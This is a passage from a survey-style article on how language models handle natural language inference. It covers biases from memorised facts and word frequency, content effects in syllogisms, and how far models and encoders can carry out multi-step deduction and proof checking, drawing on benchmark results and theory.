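| Generic arguments | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
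| Common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve memorized facts. Common names impair inference more than rare ones, perhaps because the training data contains a great deal about a place like Helsinki but nothing about it exporting apples.

However, these figures overstate the loss of ability. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for about 74% of the original pairs and about 40% of the pairs with common names. Its accuracy, calculated from the published precision and recall, fell only from about 68% to 65%. LLaMA's accuracy fell by about four points and PaLM's by about eight. Changing the names mainly made the models less likely to answer "entailment" overall, and had a smaller effect on how well they distinguished entailments from other pairs.

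### Comparing how common the predicates are

To test the frequency bias, McKenna and colleagues looked up each predicate's frequency in Google's counts of phrases in books from 1950 to 2019. They dropped the third of the premise-hypothesis pairs whose predicates were closest in frequency. To keep remembered facts from affecting the results, they used random premises and generic arguments, so that "Location X taxes food Y" might precede "Location X exports food Y". A model should accept almost none of these hypotheses. The models accepted a hypothesis more often when its predicate was more common than the premise's, by a factor of 1.6 for LLaMA, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

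They then divided the original pairs by whether each bias gives the right answer. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the hypothesis is a familiar fact, so attestation agrees with the label. If the two sentences are swapped, the hypothesis is still a familiar fact but no longer follows from the premise, since Google might have built YouTube itself. The scores in the table summarise performance over all confidence thresholds, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

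| Model | Attestation agrees with label | Attestation opposes label | Frequency agrees with label | Frequency opposes label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

When remembered facts point to the wrong label, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 do little better than guessing. With generic arguments, the attestation gap shrinks for all three models (from 57 points to 18 for LLaMA), while the average frequency gap grows from 10 points to 16. The models seem to rely more on frequency when they have no facts to recall.

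The group sizes show that a model would gain much more on this dataset from learning the frequency rule than from relying on memory. Attestation agrees with the label for only 53–56% of the pairs, so a model that answered purely from memory would barely beat guessing. Frequency agrees with the label for 82% of the pairs with a clear difference in frequency (972 of 1,192).

The attestation effect varies more on RTE-1, a dataset from the first textual entailment competition that has more complex sentences. PaLM scored 87.1 when attestation agreed with the label and 83.4 when it did not, but GPT-3.5's gap was still 37 points.

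### Instructions and a workaround

The models might have been judging whether the hypothesis was true instead of whether the premise entailed it. To test this, McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the statements were hypothetical and that it should "ignore the veracity of these statements". Its rate of false "entailment" answers with random premises fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the others, so the first rate was still about 2.2 times the second.

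Newer models had the same problem. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Levy/Holt with no worked examples. Both scored above 80 when attestation agreed with the label and about 0 when it opposed it.

Liu and colleagues found a way to make the bias useful. Suppose the question is whether "Lions are fed on hay" entails "Lions eat hay". The hypothesis is false, so a biased model rejects a valid inference. Their method has the LLM replace the names to produce true premises, such as "Horses are fed on hay", and then asks whether horses eat hay. Whatever a true premise entails is also true, so the model's memory now tends to favour the right answer. Averaging over about ten such versions raised Llama 3's overall score from 36.7 to 50.9, and its score on the pairs where attestation favours the wrong answer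 from 0 to 23.8. The method also strengthened the frequency bias, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the LLM's choice of popular names.

### What fine-tuning repairs and what it leaves

Another remedy is to fine-tune an LLM on inference pairs where recalling facts doesn't help. Cheng, Li and colleagues did this in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning Using Entailment Graphs* (2025). They used entailment graphs, which link each predicate to those it entails, to generate valid inferences with counterfactual statements. Training on these pairs improved the models' inference and reduced hallucination.

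In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared the average frequency of verbs in premises and hypotheses. In the entailed pairs of MNLI, RTE, Levy/Holt and the entailment-graph data, verbs were more frequent in the hypothesis than in the premise. The difference was small in MNLI (72.7 against 69.3 on their scale) and very large in the entailment-graph data (209 against 36). Training on the entailment-graph data therefore discourages models from relying on remembered facts but rewards them for relying on word frequency.

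They fine-tuned four LLMs on the entailment-graph data and tested them on Levy/Holt. The scores below are not rescaled, so guessing gets roughly 50.

| Model | Frequency agrees, before | Frequency agrees, after | Frequency opposes, before | Frequency opposes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
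| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning mostly raised the scores on pairs where frequency already helps, by 7 to 18 points for the three small models and one point for the large one. Scores on opposing pairs moved by less than three points in either direction, which gives little support to Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning weakens reasoning from common predicates to rare ones.

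Word frequency is a useful cue because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, general verbs such as "talk" are on average about three times as common as the specific verbs beneath them, such as "whisper". A model that prefers the more common predicate is therefore often right. But it will fail on pairs where the general word is rarer, and often in sentences with "not", where entailment runs from general to specific.

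### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Levy/Holt tests knowledge of words along with inference, because a model has to know that defeating involves playing. Syllogisms remove most of that difficulty. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories with "all", "no", "some" or "some ... not". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whatever the categories, so a valid syllogism can have a false conclusion if a premise is false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give an example of each combination of validity and truth.

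| | Conclusion true in the real world | Conclusion false in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

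The valid examples assume, as traditional logic does, that every category has at least one member. Anyone who judges an argument by whether its conclusion is true will reject the valid argument concluding that some dogs are cats and accept the invalid one concluding that some dogs are canines.

People tend to accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, as Evans, Barston and Pollard showed in 1983. This tendency is called belief bias. It is one kind of "content effect", a term for any influence of subject matter on a judgement of logical form. *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in LLMs on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. *If Pigs Could Fly* (2025) extended the finding to several rules of propositional logic, the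 logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not".

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the effect in ten LLMs, using a set of 1,280 syllogisms. Let $A$ be accuracy on one of the four combinations. The content effect is the average advantage that a model gets when plausibility and validity point the same way:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\bigr]$$

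Here "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. A value of 0 means plausibility has no influence on average, and 1 means it decides every answer.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
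| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

When answering directly, both models rejected about four in ten valid arguments with false conclusions. Writing out the steps removed most of those errors. Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained to reason at length, had a content effect close to zero.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

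To find out where the bias comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the vectors that a model computes just before it answers. They averaged the vectors for all the arguments that the model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space:

$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}$$

They calculated a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements such as "Some dogs are cats" were true. Adding or subtracting either vector in late layers reversed nearly all of the model's answers to the corresponding question.

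In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and plausibility had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two control directions, for harmless requests and for more general words, had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, the plausibility vector also reversed judgements of validity, and the validity vector reversed judgements of truth. Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the validity and plausibility directions were more closely aligned.

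This shows a causal link, but not necessarily a confusion of two logical concepts. Both questions require a favourable or unfavourable verdict, so a shared direction for "yes" in the late layers could produce much the same result. The control tasks only partly test for this. Step-by-step reasoning also greatly reduced the content effect but left the alignment about as strong, so alignment cannot be the whole cause.

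The researchers also reduced the bias without retraining. They subtracted the average vector for the truth question from the average for the validity question, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it at one layer. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. It made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility.

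Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias comes from the training text. They reason that most valid arguments people write down also have true premises, so a model seldom sees one about canines that are cats.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a yearly workshop at which research teams compete on shared language tasks, made content effects the subject of its Task 11 in 2026. Systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of plausibility. Subtask 1 was in English and Subtask 3 in 12 languages, while Subtasks 2 and 4 added irrelevant premises that the system had to filter out. The ranking for Subtasks 1 and 3 used

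$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \mathrm{CE})}$$

with both quantities in percentage points. The content effect here averages four absolute differences in accuracy, two between plausible and implausible arguments and two between valid and invalid ones. It therefore also penalises a system that simply prefers the answer "valid", and chance differences add up instead of cancelling out.

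Several teams reached a perfect score on Subtask 1 without having an LLM judge whether the arguments were valid. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned an encoder on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of them written by a program, including some with nonsense words in place of real categories. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." A program then checked the form against a list of valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also scored 100 with the same kind of lookup.

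Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a small LLM to translate each sentence into logical notation and a theorem prover to judge the result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used an LLM as the judge and fine-tuned it on syllogisms with placeholders in place of real-world names.

| System on Subtask 1 | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
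| Shaikh and colleagues, fine-tuned encoder | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and a program | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.4% | 2.13 | 45.7 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 2.15 | 44.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues, Qwen3 4B and a prover | 95.3% | 3.21 | 39.1 |

The gap between 100 and 45.7 looks enormous but comes from a handful of items. The test set has 191 syllogisms, about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility. A single mistake lowers one group's accuracy by about 2.1 points, which changes two of the four differences and gives a content effect of 1.04. The score is then

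$$\frac{99.48}{1 + \ln(2.04)} \approx 58$$

so one error costs 42 points. Kartáč and colleagues calculated the content effect that an unbiased system would show by chance. If its accuracy is $a$ in every group and each group has $N$ items, the expected value is about

$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

Muhamad and colleagues attribute two of Gemini's mistakes to plausibility bias, but at its accuracy of 98.4%, random mistakes would produce a content effect of about 2.0, close to the 2.13 they measured. Using simulations, Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions to Subtask 1 had a content effect too large to be chance.

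Small models do show a clear bias. On 500 of the training examples, Qwen3 4B answering alone had an accuracy of 84.2% and a content effect of 14.7. The content effect rose to 20.2 when Kartáč and colleagues gave the model the arguments already translated into logical formulas. The formulas still named their categories with ordinary words, so the notation did not hide the subject matter.

Translating arguments into formal logic can let the bias back in. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, had five LLM classifiers vote and used a logic solver to settle three-to-two splits. The solver overruled the majority 30 times and was wrong in 11 of those cases, always by rejecting a valid syllogism. Eight of the 11 syllogisms had unbelievable content. The solver works only from the logical structure, but an LLM extracts that structure from the full text, so the bias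 may enter at that step.

The perfect scores also reflect a narrow ability. Syllogisms have 256 possible forms, 24 of them valid, so a system needs only to recognise the form behind the paraphrase. On Subtask 1, Shaikh and colleagues' encoder scored 100 even without the training terms added to suppress bias. On Subtask 4, with irrelevant premises and 12 languages, their accuracy was 89.1% and their score was 37.8.

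### Whether the bias is a fault

Readers normally use prior knowledge, and NLI's looser standard allows this. Taken literally, that standard makes a well-known fact follow from any premise. A person asked "Given that George Bush resided in Texas, is it true that George Bush is a politician from Texas?" could sensibly answer yes. Some of the false "entailment" answers on Levy/Holt may therefore be reasonable answers to a slightly different question, whether the hypothesis is true.

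This explains only part of the evidence. GPT-3.5 saw four explained examples before choosing between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and telling it to ignore whether the statements were true barely changed its answers. Useful background knowledge is also no reason to reject a sound inference about Helsinki's exports, or to prefer a hypothesis because its verb is common.

The distinction matters when an LLM answers questions about a document. Suppose an employer's handbook gives staff ten days of bereavement leave, while most handbooks give three. Knowing what bereavement leave is helps the LLM understand the handbook, but it will answer wrongly if it gives the usual three days instead of the handbook's ten. McKenna and colleagues warn of this risk for legal documents and staff rulebooks.

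The comparison with people defends models' reasoning ability better than it defends their answers. Psychologists do not conclude from belief bias that people cannot reason. The most influential account attributes the bias to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can correct. LLMs behave similarly. Qwen3-14B accepted 61% of valid arguments with false conclusions when it answered directly and 92.5% when it wrote out its steps. A content effect in direct answers is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reason about logical form.

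But people and models can make similar errors for different reasons, and McKenna and colleagues did not collect human answers to their random-premise pairs, so the comparison rests mostly on syllogisms. A model that rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is false fails the logical requirement, even if many people would reject it too. Gemini 3 Flash's results suggest that stronger models now seldom make this mistake on English syllogisms. The attestation results on Levy/Holt are weak evidence about models that reason before answering, because they come from models released in 2024 or earlier that answered without long reasoning.

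## Deduction over several steps

A syllogism reaches its conclusion in one step. Longer arguments take several steps, and the conclusion of each becomes a premise for the next. A model can get each step right in isolation and still fail on a long argument, so deduction over several steps is a harder test of the logical requirement.

### Forward chaining

The simplest problems of this kind consist of facts and if-then rules. For example:

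- Facts: Alice is calm. Alice is tall.
- Rule 1: Calm people are neat.
- Rule 2: If someone is neat and tall, they are brave.
- Rule 3: Brave people are loud.
- Rule 4: If someone is loud and rich, they are proud.

Forward chaining solves such a problem in rounds. Each round adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all known, and the procedure stops when a round adds nothing new.

| Round | Rule that applies | New conclusion |
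|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1, because Alice is calm | Alice is neat |
| 2 | Rule 2, because Alice is neat and tall | Alice is brave |
| 3 | Rule 3, because Alice is brave | Alice is loud |
| 4 | None, because nothing shows that Alice is rich | None |

"Alice is loud" follows at depth 3, meaning it takes three rounds to reach. "Alice is proud" does not follow. Its NLI label would be neutral, but datasets of this kind usually count anything unprovable as false. With only two possible answers, guessing scores 50%. Since the rules are arbitrary, knowing what calm people are like does not help.

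### Training an encoder to follow rules

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained RoBERTa to read a set of facts, rules and a statement in one pass and answer whether the statement was true or false. A program generated five datasets of 100,000 random problems, with up to 16 facts and nine rules per problem, and worked out the answers by forward chaining. The datasets differed in how many steps of deduction their questions required.

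| Deepest questions in training | Accuracy at depth 1 | Accuracy at depth 3 | Accuracy at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 23.1% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 71.1% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The scores far below 50% come from a shortcut. At depth 0, a true statement appears among the facts, so a model trained only on such questions learns to label any statement not listed there as false. Most statements in the deep questions are true, so the model gets most of them wrong.

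The result in the fourth row was the main reason for optimism, because a model trained only on questions up to depth 3 answered 97.6% of depth-5 questions correctly. Clark and colleagues called their models limited "soft theorem provers", but left open whether a model that reproduces a reasoner's answers is itself reasoning.

They also deleted sentences one at a time. Deleting a sentence that the proof did not need left RoBERTa's answer unchanged more than 99% of the time. Deleting one that the proof needed should change the answer from true to false, and it did in 81% of cases. RoBERTa's answers therefore depended largely but not completely on the proof, although it answered 99.4% of the intact problems correctly.

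### The same problems sampled in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether an encoder with near-perfect scores has learned forward chaining. They defined a closed set of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions per rule. Depth ranges from 0 to 6. Every problem follows the same template, so the language adds no difficulty.

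"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" begins by proving that BERT is large enough to solve SimpleLogic problems, using weights chosen by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query. Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, and the last also checks whether the query has been proved. A BERT with $n$ layers can therefore solve any SimpleLogic problem of depth $n-2$ or less, which is depth 10 for the 12-layer version. When the network was built, it solved every problem correctly.

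They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples. Picking problems uniformly from the whole set would not work, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods, and each can produce every problem in the set:

- Rule-first sampling draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills in the rules and facts, and then computes the answer.
- Label-first sampling decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, and then draws rules and facts that agree with that decision.

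Each method supplied 560,000 problems, spread evenly over the seven depths. The table gives accuracy at four of them.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
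| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Forward chaining gives the right answer regardless of how a problem was sampled, so a model that had learned it would do equally well in every row. BERT did well only on problems sampled the same way as its training problems. Training on both kinds of problems helped, but a small change to the label-first sampling method brought accuracy at depth 6 back to near chance.

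Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The table supports the slightly weaker claim that BERT had not learned a procedure that works at every depth. The model trained on rule-first problems was still 96% accurate on label-first problems of depth 3, which is hard to explain if it had learned nothing about how rules combine.

### Why the cues cannot all be removed

BERT did well on the kind of problem it was trained on because those problems contain cues to their answers. One cue is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so problems with more rules more often have the answer "true", and a model can beat guessing by counting rules. Among the rule-first problems, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

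The link between the number of rules and the answer follows from logic, so almost any natural way of generating problems will contain this cue. The cue "nobody" in SNLI, by contrast, comes from annotators' habits.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the cue by discarding surplus problems until half of those with any given number of rules were true. Of 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 are false, so a balanced set keeps 339 and throws the rest away. To end up with as many problems as before, the researchers have to generate about seven times as many to begin with. In general, if a share $p$ of the problems have the more common answer, only $2(1-p)$ of them survive, and the generator must produce

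$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. This number grows quickly when $p$ is close to 1. Balancing problems with up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times the data, or roughly 56 million problems. They stopped at 80 rules, which covers 90% of the problems and took 5.6 million.

Even this partial balancing raised accuracy on label-first problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. The BERT trained on unbalanced data scored 95.5% on unbalanced problems of that depth but 88.3% on balanced ones, so it had been using the number of rules.

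Many other cues remain, including the number of facts and the average length of the rules, measured in adjectives, with each fact counted as a rule of length one. Longer rules have more conditions, so they apply less often. Combinations of cues predict the answer better than single cues and are harder to remove.

| Problems with | Share that are true | Times as much data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
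| 15 facts and an average length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Removing every cue this way is therefore not feasible. But the estimate applies only to discarding surplus problems, and there are other ways to balance a dataset. A generator could also pair each provable problem with a copy that changes one necessary fact. The two versions would have the same number of rules and facts but opposite answers, which would balance all such counts at once. Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

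### Fragments of English

SimpleLogic has only one kind of rule. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, varied the grammar instead. Their models classified sets of 15 to 30 sentences by whether all the sentences could be true together. This also tests entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when they contradict its negation. For example, "Every artist is a beekeeper", "Every beekeeper is a carpenter", "No carpenter is a dentist" and "Some artist is a dentist" cannot all be true, so the first three entail that no artist is a dentist.

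They generated random sets of sentences from five fragments of English, labelled them with a theorem prover, and fine-tuned RoBERTa and two similar encoders on 60,000 sets per fragment. The table ranks the fragments by their known worst-case difficulty for any computer program and gives the encoders' average accuracy.

| What the fragment adds to "every", "some" and "no" | Example | Worst-case difficulty | Accuracy |
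|---|---|---|---|
| Negated nouns | No non-artist is a dentist. | 1 (lowest) | 76% |
| Verbs with objects | Every artist chases some beekeeper. | 1 | 93% |
| Relative clauses | Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter. | 2 | 94% |
| Relative clauses with "not" | Every artist who is not a dentist is a carpenter. | 3 | 80% |
| Verbs with objects, and negated nouns | Every non-artist chases some beekeeper. | 4 (highest) | 74% |

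Accuracy does not follow the fragments' difficulty ranking. It is only two points lower on the hardest fragment than on one of the easiest, probably because random problems are rarely hard. Most contradictions in the data had short proofs, and the theorem prover typically needed only three or four of the sentences, however many there were.

Schlegel and colleagues sorted the contradictory sets by the length of their proofs to find out what the encoders had learned. Encoders trained on ordinary random data did about 25 points worse on contradictions with long proofs than on those with short ones. Encoders trained only on long proofs did worse on short ones. In the fragment with relative clauses, they recognised 99% of the contradictions with the longest proofs and 33% of those with short ones. Contradictions with short proofs would be easier for a method that checks consistency.

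They also built contradictions from chains of a chosen length. RoBERTa trained on chains of two to six links scored 96% on chains of up to ten, so it could extend the pattern to longer chains, but it scored 54% on ordinary random problems from the same fragment.

### Problems of at most three steps

The number of steps may not be the main difficulty. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight small LLMs on 100,000 problems that need at most three steps, with premises such as "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid". They tested the models, which answered directly, on new problems of the same kind and on problems of at most three steps from Zhang and colleagues' two sampling methods. The table shows accuracy on the three-step problems.

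| System | Same kind as training | Rule-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 96.4% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 97.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 76.8% | 57.2% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 72.0% | 53.2% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini, reasoning model | 98.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% |

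With so few steps, the test problems cannot have a logical structure that was missing from the training data. Ariyani and colleagues traced the losses to how the problems were presented. The label-first problems repeat some premises, and both of Zhang and colleagues' methods put simple facts after the rules, whereas the training data mixed facts and rules. Moving the facts to the front lowered even Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 14 points. Adding such variations to the training data narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

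The paper's title overstates its results. Its evidence of brittleness comes from models that answer in one pass, and the only strong reasoning model in the comparison made about four mistakes in each set of 250 three-step problems.

### What one pass can compute

A network that answers in one pass has a fixed number of layers, while a deduction can need any number of steps. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT, each layer does one round of deduction, and a 12-layer network can do at most ten rounds. A network could cover more steps if each rule had a single condition. One layer could join "calm people are neat" and "neat people are brave" into "calm people are brave", the next could join two such results, and the length covered would double with each layer. This generally doesn't work for rules with two conditions, because each condition needs its own proof.

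Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved theorems that formalize this intuition. Earlier work, some of it their own, had shown that a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and LLMs) that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve when its components can take majority votes. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, forward chaining in general lies outside this class, so any such transformer, however well trained, gives the wrong answer on some sets of facts and rules.

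Written steps change this because the model reads its own output. In the example about Alice, once the model has written "Alice is neat", that sentence is a fact in its input, and the remaining problem has depth 2 instead of 3. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate an ordinary step-by-step computer by writing one token per step. The problems it can solve then depend on how many tokens it may write for an input of length $n$.

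| Tokens written before answering | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and still not whether two points in a network of one-way links are connected |
| About $n$ | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide while reading the input once |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether two points in such a network are connected |
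| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including forward chaining |

Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected is the same problem as chaining rules that each have one condition, which is the core of the easiest fragments in Schlegel and colleagues' study. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues: writing out intermediate steps lets a neural network of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

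The negative theorems concern inputs of unbounded length, so a large network may still solve in one pass every problem that anyone gives it. The positive theorems assume a slightly idealised transformer and show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find those weights, as happened with BERT on SimpleLogic.

### Reasoning models on long deductions

The theorems do not establish how effectively trained models use their written steps. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight reasoning models on 2,400 problems written in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. Each rule can be used in only one way, so the model never has to choose between paths. Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable query, so a model cannot find the answer by counting rules. Depth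 ranges from 0 to 22, and median program length ranges from 133 to 62,000 tokens.

All eight models did almost perfectly on the shallowest problems, and most were near chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 was the best and stayed accurate up to depth 16, then fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12. A Prolog interpreter solves the largest program in half a second.

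Most models failed by answering "unprovable" too often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, usually on the grounds that a fact was missing when the program contained it. It also correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable queries, but only 11% of its written chains for those named the missing fact, so its correct answers came mostly from a general tendency to answer "unprovable".

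The evidence of faulty reasoning is weaker for GPT-5.5. It correctly rejected 84 queries at depth 22 and identified the missing fact in 34 of those cases. OpenAI shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and in 29 of the other 50 cases that summary was vague or absent. In the remaining 21, the summary attributed the rejection to a fact or condition that was provable.

Longer problems here also need more deduction steps. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran four open models on new programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked questions of different depths about each one. Accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where a model only has to find one fact in the text, to 68.3% at depth 10. On the original short programs, accuracy at depth 0 was 99.1%. Length therefore lowers accuracy even when no deduction is needed, and its effect is about as large as that of depth.

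The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. A proof has to use every rule, and at depth 22 copying out the rules once would use almost all of those tokens. This limit may partly explain the collapse at the greatest depths. It cannot explain the difficulty at depth 10, where the programs are short, except for the Qwen3.5 models, which ran out of tokens there. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

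A model can also answer correctly without finding a solution. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave open models lists of statements such as "either Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". The models had to say whether the statements could all be true and, if so, assign everyone to a team. On one type of problem with 50 statements, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "yes" every time but gave a valid assignment only 8.3% of the time. When the statements could not all be true, its accuracy fell from 91.7% with five statements to 40.0% with 100. Reordering the statements changed the scores, and having an LLM rewrite them as short detective or spy stories lowered the scores by about 25 points.

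### Search and proof checking

A model can reach a correct answer through a bad argument, so a stricter test requires the argument and uses a program to check it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in a formal language small enough to fit into a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced valid proofs for 94% of the problems in a basic proof-writing task, and GPT-4.1 did so for 35%. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 succeeded on 22%. The strongest models now do well on several of the basic tasks, but no model solves the hardest.

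Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof checker overlooks small slips of notation and reports the first real mistake. Its results showed that models often had a good plan for a proof but failed to carry it out. Models also wrote steps that they rejected when shown the same inference by itself. They could recognise a valid step but did not apply this ability reliably while writing.

Small error rates matter more as a proof gets longer. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its errors. It would complete a 100-step proof without a mistake 37% of the time, and a 500-step proof less than 1% of the time. If a program checked each step and the model tried again after each rejection, the 500-step proof would take about 505 attempts in total, and the result would be certain to be valid. The model would still have to propose useful steps.

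Mathematicians use the program Lean to check proofs. The author, human or machine, writes the proof as code, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. The company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate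 and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

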